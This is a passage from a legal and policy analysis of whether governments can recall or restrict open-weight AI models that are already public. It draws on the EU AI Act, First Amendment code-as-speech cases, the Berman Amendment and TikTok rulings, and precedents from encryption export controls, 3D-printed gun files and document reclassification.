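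If the goal is to reduce use of Alder, the hosting ban best combines legal safety with practical effect. The possession ban would also lead some people to delete the model, but they were already unlikely to misuse it. It would be much harder to enforce and might require compensation.

### Withdrawal and recall under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act expressly covers older models. It sets special rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning the companies that develop such models and put them on the EU market. Under Article 111, a provider whose model was on the market before August 2, 2025 has until August 2, 2027 to comply. Providers of newer models get no such delay, so if Alder came out in January 2026, its developer had to comply from the start.

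Some of these duties concern work that is already finished. For example, a provider has to document how it trained a model even if the training ended in 2024. An American court might call this a new duty on a completed transaction, but the EU legislature stated its intention clearly and gave companies two years to prepare. The duties apply to a company still supplying the model, so they do not punish the original release.

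The deadline for a modified model depends on when both it and the original were released. According to *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, the modified version also has until August 2027 to comply if both were on the market before August 2025. If both came later, neither gets extra time. If only the original was on the market before August 2025, the wording of Article 111 suggests that only the original gets the extra time, provided that the changes are large enough to make the person who made them a provider too.

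The EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on July 27, 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The regulation postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps the 2027 deadline for older general-purpose models.

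It also sets a new deadline for systems that generate images, sound, video or text and were on the market before August 2, 2026. They had until December 2 to comply with a duty to mark their output as AI-generated. Most older high-risk systems are covered only if their design changes significantly. The EU has thus chosen a separate cut-off for each kind of product instead of one general rule for all existing products.

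The European Commission's strongest power over a released model is in *Article 93*, which lets it request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". If a provider does not comply with a request, Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer its own commitments.

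Article 93 can apply to a model that is given away for free. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* includes the Act's definition of making a model available, which covers free supply in the course of a commercial activity. That definition would almost certainly cover a company that publishes weights to attract customers, but it might not cover a volunteer who reposts them as a hobby.

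The Commission does not appear to have required any provider to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Its power to fine these providers began only on August 2, 2026, so the lack of cases is weak evidence of how it will use Article 93.

Withdrawal is fairly easy to apply to open weights. The provider can take down its page, stop selling access and end its support for the model in Europe. Recall is harder to interpret. Article 3 of the Act defines recall of an AI *system* as a measure that aims to have it returned, taken out of service or disabled, but the Act does not define recall of a *model*. If the Commission borrowed the definition for systems, the word "aims" would suggest that a provider must make a genuine effort but need not succeed.

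A provider that doesn't hold the copies could still write to every customer it knows, publish a warning that explains the danger, and ask Hugging Face and other hosts to remove mirrors. It could also send hosts the checksums of its original files and help them recognize close derivatives. If it runs a product that depends on the model, it could switch that product to another model. A car maker does something similar when it recalls a faulty car, since it has to contact the owners but usually cannot take the car from their garages. But a car maker can often find the owners through registration records and offer a free repair, whereas Alder's developer has no list of users and may have nothing better to offer them.

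The provider could not meet a request to retrieve every copy, because it has no legal claim to copies it released under an irrevocable licence, and Article 93 is addressed to providers, not to the hospital or a volunteer who hosts a mirror. It could challenge such a request as neither "necessary" nor "appropriate", the two conditions in Article 93. It would have a much weaker case against a request to notify users and hosts, but the Commission would need other legal powers to make those users and hosts act on the notice.

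## Free speech and the exemption for informational materials

The First Amendment's protections for speech and the press may also limit what the US government can do about published weights. If weights count as speech, the government would have had great difficulty blocking Alder's release in January. By June, it would have to show that restricting further copies could still do some good. Some national-security orders must also comply with the Berman Amendment, a law that exempts "informational materials" from the president's emergency economic powers.

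### Stopping publication before and after a secret is out

A *prior restraint* forbids speech in advance, usually through a court order or a licensing requirement. American courts distrust it more than punishment after publication, because the public never sees what the government suppressed. In June 1971, the government asked the courts to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the request 6–3 in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), because the government had not overcome the "heavy presumption" against any prior restraint.

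The six Supreme Court justices in the majority disagreed about whether the government could ever justify a prior restraint. According to an encyclopedia entry on *New York Times Co. v. United States*, Justices Black and Douglas would never have allowed one. Justice Brennan would have required proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause a harm comparable to endangering a troop ship at sea. Justice White did not rule out every such injunction, but he voted against this one partly because many unauthorized people already had the documents, so it was "doubtful at best" that an order would prevent the harm.

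If weights are speech, the government would almost certainly fail Justice Brennan's test in New York Times v. United States, which requires proof that publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause grave harm, because the harm from a model depends on what someone later does with it. Justice White's point that an injunction is unlikely to prevent harm once material has spread becomes stronger as more mirrors of Alder go online.

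Eight years later, the government did win an order against a magazine. Howard Morland had used public sources and interviews to write an article for The Progressive about how a hydrogen bomb works. In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked its publication in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* He doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He could also rely on the Atomic Energy Act, whereas the government had no such statute in the Pentagon Papers case.

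The magazine then asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to lift the order because "the secret is out". It argued that the article's three main concepts (separate stages, compression and radiation coupling) were already public. Warren refused in June. In September, a newspaper in Madison published a letter by the computer programmer Charles Hansen that contained much of the same information. The government then gave up, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November, according to the entry *United States v. Progressive Inc* in MTSU's First Amendment encyclopedia.

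No appeals court ruled on the order, so the case did not establish that publication elsewhere ends the government's right to an injunction. Warren had rejected an early version of that argument. The case does show how quickly an injunction against one publisher can become pointless. Alder's developer could make a stronger argument than the magazine, because people disputed how much of Morland's explanation was already available, whereas each mirror of Alder has the complete model. The government could reply that a working model is more dangerous than an explanation, but the copies it cannot reach are just as dangerous.

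Only some of the possible June rules would be prior restraints. If BIS amended section 734.7 and required a licence for each foreign download, people would need permission before publishing, which is the classic form of prior restraint. A hosting ban passed by Congress, with penalties for hosts that break it, would usually count as punishment after the fact. It would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, but it would not face the heavy presumption against prior restraints.

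### Encryption software and a program for copying DVDs

This matters only if the First Amendment covers weights. The closest precedents concern computer code, and most of them come from the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes.

The government won the first decision, *Karn v. Department of State* (1996). Philip Karn, an engineer, wanted to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that printed the source code of several encryption programs, along with a disk containing the same code. The State Department allowed the book to be exported but required a licence for the disk. A federal judge in Washington assumed that the code was speech but upheld the requirement because the government was concerned with what the disk could do, not any idea it expressed. After the Commerce Department took over encryption controls, an appeals court sent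 the case back to the judge, and the case ended without an appeals ruling on the speech question.

If other courts followed *Karn*, the form of a file could matter as much as its contents. Exporting weights on paper would still be impractical, because Qwen3.8-27B would fill 5.4 million pages at 5,000 numbers a page.

As a graduate student in mathematics, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court in California ruled for him, two to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas. It also held that the licensing system was a prior restraint because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants no prompt access to a court. The majority added that it did "not hold that all software is expressive."

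*Bernstein*, often cited for the idea that code is speech, is no longer binding. The appeals court withdrew the opinion a few months after issuing it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing could happen, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003. The opinion's reasoning also depended on people reading and writing source code to communicate, which they don't do with weights.

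Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department said he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but needed a licence to put the programs online. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code as a way of exchanging ideas about programming. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. The court sent the case back for a judge to decide whether national security justified the rules, which the government had just relaxed.

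The comparison to a musical score gives some help to people who want to publish weights, because it means that a file can be speech even if hardly anyone understands it. But the comparison is limited, because developers publish weights for computers to run rather than for people to read.

The court in *Junger* also said that the rules faced *intermediate scrutiny* because they concerned how code functions. This standard is less demanding than the one for censoring opinions, but the government still had to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce that harm "in a direct and material way". For a model already in circulation, a court would therefore have to consider whether withdrawal slows anyone down. Download histories would be useful evidence for either side.

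In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, under a 1998 copyright law. He had posted DeCSS, a program that removes the copy protection from DVDs. A federal appeals court in New York agreed that code can be speech, even in the ones and zeros that a computer runs. It reasoned that a novel written in that form would still be a novel. But the court upheld an order that stopped Corley from posting the program or linking to it, because the order targeted the program's function rather than the information it conveyed to programmers.

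Corley had also argued that an order would be useless because DeCSS was already all over the internet. The trial judge replied that accepting this would reward people for spreading an illegal program as widely as possible before anyone could sue. His point would be less persuasive against Alder's developer, which published its model legally, but it would apply to someone who posted a hundred new mirrors in May to defeat a ban planned for June.

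*Corley* is probably the best guide to how a court would treat weights, because it is still binding in New York and concerns a functional file that was already public. A court following its reasoning could accept that weights have some protection as speech and still uphold a restriction aimed at dangerous abilities. Later lawsuits over files for 3D-printing guns tested similar arguments.

### Whether weights are speech

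No appeals court has decided whether weights are speech. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024) makes the strongest case that they are not. The paper, which defends SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed, points out that no person writes a model's weights and that even experts struggle to read them. Conduct counts as expression only if someone means to convey a particular message and others are likely to understand it, and publishing weights seems to fail both conditions.

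*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) makes a similar distinction between source code, which people use to share ideas, and weights, which mainly give instructions to machines. Salib (2024) extends the argument to a model's answers, claiming that they are not the speech of the user or the developer, just as a child's remarks are not the speech of the child's parents. Salib would give models the weaker protection that courts give to tools for making speech. The same few scholars wrote all of these pieces, so their agreement carries less weight than agreement among independent scholars would.

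On the opposing side, an article in Lawfare calls language models a form of "pure speech" because developers build them from human writing to model how people express themselves. It concludes, though it calls the point contestable, that restrictions should face *strict scrutiny*, which would require the government to have a compelling reason for the rule and to go no further than necessary. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues more generally that the First Amendment limits the government's power over both the publication and the use of open models. CDT (2024), a digital-rights group, told NTIA that the government might need to tailor its policies on open models to satisfy the First Amendment.

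The objection that people can't read model weights is fairly weak, because *Junger* protected code that most people can't read, and researchers may get better at interpreting weights. The objection about authorship is harder for the pro-speech side to answer. Its best response is that developers choose what a model learns and how it behaves, much as an editor chooses what goes into a magazine. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some choices about which posts to show users as expression. That argument suits a developer that deliberately gives its model a political outlook, but not one that trains a model to predict protein structures.

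A rule's purpose may therefore matter more than the status of weights in general. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that a model's output is speech, and warns against letting the government decide what answers AI may give. Even Salib and colleagues agree that a ban on AI criticizing the government would be unconstitutional. If Congress banned hosting Chinese models because they repeat Communist Party positions on Taiwan, people on both sides of the debate would have reason to object. A ban on models that can design a pathogen, regardless of the political views in their output, would be much easier to defend.

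Americans would bring the constitutional claim over a Chinese model, because foreign companies abroad generally have no First Amendment rights. Americans do have a right to receive information from other countries. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold Communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. An American host or researcher could rely on that case if a court accepted that model weights are information protected by the First Amendment.

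### Vagle's proposal for licences

Congress might not want to wait for the courts to decide whether model weights are speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) accepts that the answer is unclear but argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections anyway. These protections would make the system more likely to survive if the courts later decide that weights are speech, and would give developers a fairer process even if they don't.

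The usual model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court required the board either to approve a film quickly or to go to court and prove that the film was unprotected, and the judge then had to rule promptly. Courts don't require all of this for permits that don't depend on the content of speech, such as park permits, so a licensing law for weights that met the *Freedman* standard might offer more protection than the Constitution requires.

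If such a law had been in force when Alder's developer applied for a licence, the agency might have had 30 days to grant one or ask a court to block the release, based on clear criteria such as a measured ability to help make biological weapons. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could have published.

That last step is the main difficulty with applying film law to AI. A state could still act against later screenings of a film its censor approved by mistake, but an agency that mistakenly allowed Alder's release could not get the copies back. Officials would therefore want longer deadlines than *Freedman* allows, and they might need time to test the model or protect classified evidence. A law could allow a short extension for the most capable models while keeping court review.

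The proposal does little for a model that is already public, because an agency could not keep up if it had to go to court over each new download of Alder. By then, another constitutional protection, due process, might matter more to developers. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that due process requires the government to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. If a licence creates such an interest, the government would probably have to give the developer notice and a hearing before taking it away.

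### The Berman Amendment

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, is the legal basis for most US sanctions. It lets the president block transactions involving foreign property after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. In 1988, after officials had seized magazines and books from countries under embargo, Congress added the Berman Amendment, 50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3). The amendment bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate, "directly or indirectly", imports or exports of "information or informational materials". In 1994 Congress added newer media, such as CD-ROMs, and extended the protection to any "format or medium of transmission".

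The exemption might protect weights even if the First Amendment does not, because the statute uses the word "information" and does not mention human expression. A file of numbers that anyone can download from abroad is information in the ordinary sense. The government could reply that all the statute's examples, from films to news feeds, communicate something to people, whereas weights are a product that runs on a computer. Neither reading is clearly right. The lawsuit over the Fable order includes a version of the first argument, but about a hosted model.

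The most detailed rulings on the amendment concern TikTok. In August 2020, President Trump used IEEPA to order action against the video app and its Chinese owner, ByteDance. The Commerce Department then banned American companies from offering the app in their stores, hosting it, delivering its content, carrying its traffic under direct contracts or using its code in other software. An order against a Chinese open-weight model would probably look similar, with Hugging Face in place of the app store.

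In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia stopped the app-store ban hours before it was due to take effect. The government argued that it had only regulated deals between businesses. Nichols replied that restricting those deals was a way of stopping Americans from sharing videos, photographs and news across borders, which made the ban an indirect regulation of informational materials. The government also warned that this reading would give foreign adversaries an area beyond IEEPA's reach. Nichols thought there was "something to this argument" but that the text did not support it.

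A month later, in *Marland v. Trump* (2020), Judge Wendy Beetlestone of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania blocked the remaining bans in a case brought by three TikTok creators. She looked mainly at the bans' effect, which was to cut users off from an app with at least 600 million users worldwide. Before 1988, courts had allowed embargoes that interfered with publications incidentally. Beetlestone held that Congress had added the word "indirectly" to end that practice.

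In December, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked all five bans but used a different test. Nichols now asked what the government was trying to control. In his example, the government might lawfully shut down the New York Times for smuggling drugs with its newspapers, but not to keep out Russian propaganda, even if officials acted only against its banks and paper suppliers. The government's documents listed Chinese propaganda as a reason for acting against TikTok, so the bans failed his test. He also faulted Commerce for ignoring the obvious alternative of waiting to see whether ByteDance sold the app.

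Both judges issued preliminary orders, based on what they thought TikTok and its users were likely to prove. President Biden withdrew the ban in 2021 before an appeals court ruled. Other courts may therefore follow these decisions but don't have to.

### Sanctions on a model like Kimi K3

Suppose the Treasury used IEEPA to stop American hosts from offering Moonshot's Kimi K3. Under Beetlestone's test, the order would probably be unlawful if weights are informational materials, because it would have the effect of cutting off their import. Under Nichols's test, the result would depend on officials' written reasons. An order meant to keep biased answers away from Americans would fail. An order meant to deprive Moonshot of money would be easier to defend. An appeals court had allowed restrictions on travel to Cuba that made it harder to import posters, because they were meant to deny Cuba foreign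 currency. But Moonshot earns nothing directly from a free download, so that reason would better support a ban on paying the company.

The Treasury might instead say it was punishing Moonshot for distilling American models. IEEPA has a provision on economic espionage in cyberspace, added in 2014. Nichols accepted that fighting such espionage is a legitimate purpose, but he held that the provision creates no exception to the Berman Amendment. The amendment's own exceptions, including one for material covered by the Espionage Act, apply to exports, not to a Chinese model coming into the United States.

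A Treasury rule denies protection to informational materials "not fully created and in existence" when a transaction takes place. The rule could help people who want to keep sharing the weights, because published weights are already complete. An answer from a hosted chatbot does not exist until someone asks for it, so it would arguably fall outside the exemption. Nichols thought the rule was too broad, but even if another court upheld it, downloads would have a stronger claim to the exemption than hosted access.

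The same limit applies to the ICTS rules, which let Commerce block risky foreign technology, because they rest on a 2019 order issued under IEEPA. The TikTok bans relied on the emergency declared in that order. Harvard Law Review considers the order a poor basis for controlling exports like Fable, since it was designed for imports. It is therefore better suited to imports like Kimi K3, provided the Berman Amendment doesn't prevent its use.

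The Berman Amendment does not bind Congress. In 2024 Congress passed a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok unless ByteDance sold it, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). The Berman Amendment did not apply because Congress had acted through a new statute instead of IEEPA, so the Court considered only the First Amendment. It assumed that the law affected speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and accepted the government's concern that China could collect data on 170 million American users. It did not rely on the concern about propaganda, and it stressed that a law against another company would need separate analysis.

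This decision would help the government defend a law restricting a Chinese chatbot that runs on servers in China and collects users' conversations. It would help much less with a law restricting downloaded weights, which send nothing back to their developer. For that, Congress would need evidence of a different danger, such as hidden flaws in the code that the models write or unusual usefulness to attackers. If Congress objected mainly to the models' political answers, it would be relying on the argument that the Court avoided.

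| Rule aimed at weights | Legal basis | Does the Berman Amendment apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions that stop Americans hosting a Chinese model | IEEPA | Yes, if weights are informational materials |
| An ICTS ban on the same model | IEEPA, through the 2019 order | Yes, on the same condition |
| A new law against hosting it | The new law itself | No |
| A BIS licence requirement for exporting Alder | Export Control Reform Act | Disputed |

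The last row is disputed because the legal basis of the EAR has changed. For most of the period from 1994 to 2018, the regulations rested on IEEPA because an older export law had expired. They now rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and Harvard Law Review describes the Berman Amendment as a limit that the EAR lacks. Alder's developer could point to 50 U.S.C. 4813(b), which bars BIS from using the 2018 Act to restrict exports of items that IEEPA's exemptions protect. The government could answer that those exemptions never covered exports controlled for national security under the older law, and that a licence requirement for Alder is the modern equivalent of those controls.

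If the government is right, then apart from the First Amendment, the developer's main protection from export controls is section 734.7. BIS can rewrite that section, while only Congress can change the Berman Amendment.

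## Earlier attempts to control information already public

BIS's two exceptions to section 734.7, for encryption software and gun files, cover material that people around the world already had. Officials face a similar problem when they want to classify a government document that the public has already seen. These precedents give some idea of what a new exception for weights could achieve.

### Encryption software

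In June 1991, Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. Friends put it on American bulletin boards and internet sites, and people abroad soon had it. Strong encryption was then a munition under the Arms Export Control Act, and exporting it required a State Department licence.

In February 1993, customs agents questioned Zimmermann as part of a criminal investigation. A central question was whether putting a program on the internet counted as exporting it. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging anyone. By then, PGP had users around the world, and MIT Press had published its source code as a book. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it, which was possible because the export rules did not cover books.

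The controls had more effect on commercial products. Netscape gave most foreign customers a version of its web browser with 40-bit encryption keys, while Americans could get 128-bit keys. A 40-bit key has only about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days by testing possible values on borrowed computers. For several years, the rules kept strong encryption out of ordinary software abroad, although anyone willing to look for it could get PGP for free.

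In November 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's rules. His order stated that exports could harm national security even if similar products were available abroad. The government gave up most of that position within about three years, as American companies complained of losing sales and programmers challenged the rules in court. From January 2000, people could publish encryption source code online without waiting for approval if they told officials where it was.

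Part of the old control survives in section 734.7(b). According to the eCFR, published encryption software remains subject to the EAR unless it is publicly available object code whose source code meets certain conditions. Those conditions are now light, and since 2021 developers who publish source code have had to email officials only if the program uses non-standard cryptography. An ordinary open-source program is therefore outside the EAR, but a free program with secret source code can still be subject to it, even if millions of people have downloaded it.

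BIS could write a similar paragraph requiring developers to report the address and checksums of each open-weight release. This would take little effort and help hosts recognize exact copies, though it would not stop anyone from copying a model. The drafters would need a substitute for readable source code, perhaps safety test results.

### The Liberator pistol

The closest precedent for controlling a file after publication involves 3D-printed guns. On May 5, 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted files for printing the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days, according to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*.

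On May 8, the State Department sent the group a letter telling it to remove the files while officials decided whether the files needed a licence. The department relied on the Arms Export Control Act, as the government had with PGP, and argued that posting gun designs where foreigners could download them was an export. The group complied at once, since violations could bring fines of more than $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Officials took nearly two years to decide, then refused to exempt most of the files. Other people kept sharing them, and the originals were still on sites such as The Pirate Bay in September 2016, according to *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), a decision by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas.

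The group had sued and asked for an order allowing it to publish while the case continued. The Fifth Circuit refused, 2–1, without deciding whether the files were speech. The majority reasoned that wrongly refusing the order would temporarily deprive the group of its right to publish, whereas wrongly granting it would leave any new files online "essentially forever".

The group called this absurd because the Liberator was already on The Pirate Bay. The majority replied that the group also wanted to post new files, including some for making the part of an AR-15 rifle that American law treats as the firearm, so most of the possible harm had not happened. In her dissent, Judge Edith Jones argued that publication posed no immediate danger, partly because many of the files were already widely available. She also noted that in nearly forty years of these controls, the State Department had never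 tried to enforce them against files posted online.

The majority's reasoning would help the government stop the release of Alder's successor but would help much less against Alder itself, because it rests on the premise that publication cannot be undone and on the harm that unreleased files could still do.

In the summer of 2018, the State Department settled, agreeing to let the group publish its files and paying about $40,000 of the group's legal costs. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?*, the files went back online in late July, but within days several states persuaded a federal judge in Seattle to block the arrangement, and New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue. The group took the files down again by July 31. Until November, it mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards instead, according to *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a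 decision by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey.

### What section 734.7(c) forbids

The government was also moving most non-automatic guns from the State Department's export rules to the EAR. Section 734.7 would then have exempted from control any gun file that someone had posted online. BIS accepted that result in its first draft in May 2018 but changed its position after receiving nearly 3,000 comments, many about 3D-printed guns. BIS's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) added section 734.7(c), which keeps certain gun files under the EAR even after someone posts them online.

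The change took another 16 months to have its full effect because a judge in Seattle ordered that the files stay under the State Department's rules. That order ended on May 26, 2021, according to the Federal Register.

The provision applies to files on the internet that are ready for a 3D printer or computer-controlled milling machine to make a complete firearm or its frame or receiver, the main body of the gun. BIS's *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021), published two days after the court order ended, explained that a design file counts if software can convert it into machine instructions with little or no extra work, so changing the format doesn't avoid the rule. Anyone who wants to post such a file needs a licence first, and BIS's policy is to refuse. Criminal penalties can reach 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation.

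BIS also presumes that anything posted online is available to the whole world. To overcome this presumption, the person posting the file has to know that everyone who downloads it is in the United States or Canada, and that none of them is a citizen of a third country or on a government blacklist. Asking users to confirm this by ticking a box is not enough. If BIS applied the same standard to Alder, Hugging Face would have to check the identity and location of everyone who wanted to download the model.

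BIS's most important answer for open weights is that a gun file remains subject to the EAR regardless of when someone posted it or "how many times it may have been exported, reexported, or downloaded". Each licence covers only the people it names, so even if BIS approved one posting, anyone else would need their own licence to repost the file. BIS therefore already claims the power to control new uploads of a file that is freely available elsewhere.

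BIS said that the rule would not restrict books and magazines about making guns, and that people in the United States could still discuss the files or send them to each other by hand or mail, as long as they did not release them to foreigners. The rule also does not cover making or owning a printed gun, which other laws govern.

### What the gun rule has achieved

Export controls have probably changed how the best-known publisher behaves. Defense Distributed put its files back on its website in 2020, but now screens visitors and sends the files through encrypted connections. According to the Third Circuit, it excludes everyone outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. The first exclusion is consistent with the export rules, and the second follows from a 2018 New Jersey law. People abroad now have to get the files from a less official source.

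It is much less clear that the rule has reduced the number of files or printed guns abroad. The Liberator files had spread years before section 734.7(c) existed, and the provision does not let BIS delete copies from foreign sites. A fair test would compare downloads from those sites before and after May 2021, but nobody has a complete count.

The gun rule is also a weaker precedent for Alder than it appears. The State Department had treated these files as controlled since 2013, and the judge in Seattle struck down its 2018 permission to publish them. BIS could therefore say that the department had never authorized anyone to post them, and that section 734.7(c) continued an existing restriction. But Alder was outside the EAR from the start, so BIS would have to defend a bigger change than it made for guns.

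A rule for weights would also be harder to keep narrow. BIS defended the gun rule as a limited measure against files whose one function is to make a machine produce a firearm. A general-purpose model can help with both a pathogen and a school essay. An exception covering every model above a certain size would restrict far more lawful activity, while one limited to dangerous abilities would need reliable tests for them. However, BIS did not think it had to show an extreme danger. It conceded that the military usefulness of printed guns was "not significant" and relied on other concerns, such as arms trafficking and terrorism.

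Litigation over the gun files continues. New Jersey's law makes it a crime to give digital instructions for printing a gun to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed manufacturer. In February 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of Defense Distributed's challenge to the law. It held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code that nobody uses, or means to use, for expression. Defense Distributed had not described its files in enough detail for the court to tell whether they were code of that kind.

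If other courts adopt this test, a company that publishes weights will have to explain what people express with them. A researcher who publishes a model for others to study might have a better answer than a company that publishes one for customers to run. The Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that the group appealed in August. New Jersey at first chose not to respond but filed its brief on November 25 after the Court requested a response. The justices have not yet decided whether to take the case.

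### Documents that officials want to make secret again

From 1999, intelligence agencies and the Air Force removed thousands of historical documents from the open shelves of the US National Archives without telling the public. Archivists had already released the documents, in some cases years before, but officials treated them as still classified. The historian Matthew Aid noticed that papers he had copied earlier were missing, and newspapers reported the story in February 2006. Aid and other researchers still had their photocopies, and the National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington, posted some of them online, so the withdrawal brought the documents far more readers than they had had on the shelves.

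The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets conditions for making a document secret again after an authorized release. Under section 1.7(c), the head of the agency must personally approve the decision in writing, document by document, and find that it is needed to prevent "significant and demonstrable damage" to national security. The agency must promptly report the decision to the president's national security adviser and the office that oversees classification. The information must also be reasonably recoverable "without bringing undue attention" to it.

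Under the order, an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically end a document's classification, however many people have read it. But the recovery condition protects the public after the government has chosen to release something. Alder's release resembles a government release because its developer published it deliberately.

The order could not apply to Alder directly, because it covers only information that the US government owns, produces or controls. But its recovery condition would work well as a test for withdrawn models. Officials can check most of the relevant facts before they act, such as how many people downloaded the complete files, whether the host knows who they are, and whether anyone has posted a mirror. Under the order, even an agency head who is certain that a document is dangerous cannot reclassify it if too many people have copies.

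### A model withdrawn after an hour or a month

Suppose a little-known laboratory publishes a 54-gigabyte model at noon, discovers a serious danger and takes the model down at one o'clock. The download takes 72 minutes on a good home connection of 100 megabits per second, so only people with faster connections have the whole model. The host logged 20 complete downloads, all by named accounts, and nobody has posted a mirror.

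The laboratory could write to all 20 people that afternoon. If each has a 95% chance of deleting the model, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is about 36%. At 99%, it is about 82%. The order requires only that officials can *reasonably* recover the information, so this release would probably meet that standard, especially if the recipients were companies or universities with a reputation to protect. A larger model would be even more likely to meet it. Downloading Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes within the hour would require a connection of more than 6 gigabits per second, which few people have outside data centres and large institutions.

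An hour could still be too long for a model that many people are waiting for. The 410,100 early downloads of GLM-5.3 averaged about 610 an hour over four weeks, and the first hour was probably busier. If each of 610 holders independently had a 99% chance of complying, the chance that every copy would disappear would be about 0.2%. Some downloads would be incomplete or repeated, so there would be fewer holders than downloads, but some holders would also be anonymous.

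A month after release, any popular model would fail the test because too many strangers would have copies. The Liberator files would have failed it within two days. Alder, public since January, would fail it by a wide margin in June.

The first public mirror is therefore a better cut-off than any fixed number of hours. The developer and the host may still know where every copy is until a mirror appears, but after that they depend on the cooperation of whoever runs it and on logs they may never see. A host could give a government more time by releasing new models only to named accounts for the first day, since it could then contact everyone who had a copy.

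The condition about attention is harder to meet. Twenty emails might stay private, but a formal order against a well-known model would probably become public within days, as the June letter to Anthropic did. The publicity would probably prompt more people to save a copy of the model.

The recovery test helps in deciding whether to attempt a recall, but it would be too strict to apply to every kind of rule. A government might reasonably stop large hosts from offering a dangerous model even if it cannot recover the copies already released.

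### How weights differ from the earlier cases

| | Size | What people need to use it | Known spread | Need for updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | Fitted on a floppy disk | An ordinary computer | Worldwide, but nobody counted the copies | High |
| Liberator files | Small enough to email | A 3D printer and materials | More than 100,000 downloads in two days | Low |
| Released government document | Often a few pages | The ability to read it | Often a few photocopies | None |
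| Open weights | About 13.5 gigabytes for a compressed Qwen3.8-27B; 2.8 terabytes for Kimi K3 | Anything from a laptop to a data centre | Hundreds of thousands of downloads for a popular model | Low |

Open-weight models are far larger than the files in earlier cases, but network speeds have grown even faster than file sizes. The full version of Qwen3.8-27B is 54 gigabytes and would fill 37,500 floppy disks of 1.44 megabytes each. In 1991, a common modem sent 2,400 bits per second and would have needed 80 minutes to transfer one full disk. A gigabit connection now transfers the whole model in about seven minutes. Size still makes people more dependent on large hosts, but it slows a determined person much less than one might expect from the file sizes alone.

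A more important difference is what people need to use each one. Anyone with a computer could run PGP. Someone who downloads a gun file needs a printer and has to make each gun separately, which leaves an object that police can find. A small model is closer to PGP because using it need not leave physical evidence. A model of Kimi's size usually depends on a data centre, whose operator the government could regulate. There was no comparable company to regulate for PGP or the Liberator.

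A successful recall would remove a model more completely than a document, because a historian who returns a photocopy can still remember what it said, but nobody can memorize billions of weights. If every holder deleted the model and its derivatives, its abilities would be gone until someone trained another. But a recall would have to reach far more holders of a popular model than of a paper on an archive shelf.

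When researchers find a flaw in encryption software, its users need a corrected version from someone they trust, which gives a government some influence over the supplier. PGP also required compatible software at both ends of a conversation, so it became less useful if ordinary people were discouraged from installing it. Model weights such as Alder's, by contrast, keep working without updates, and their owner doesn't need anyone else to have a copy.

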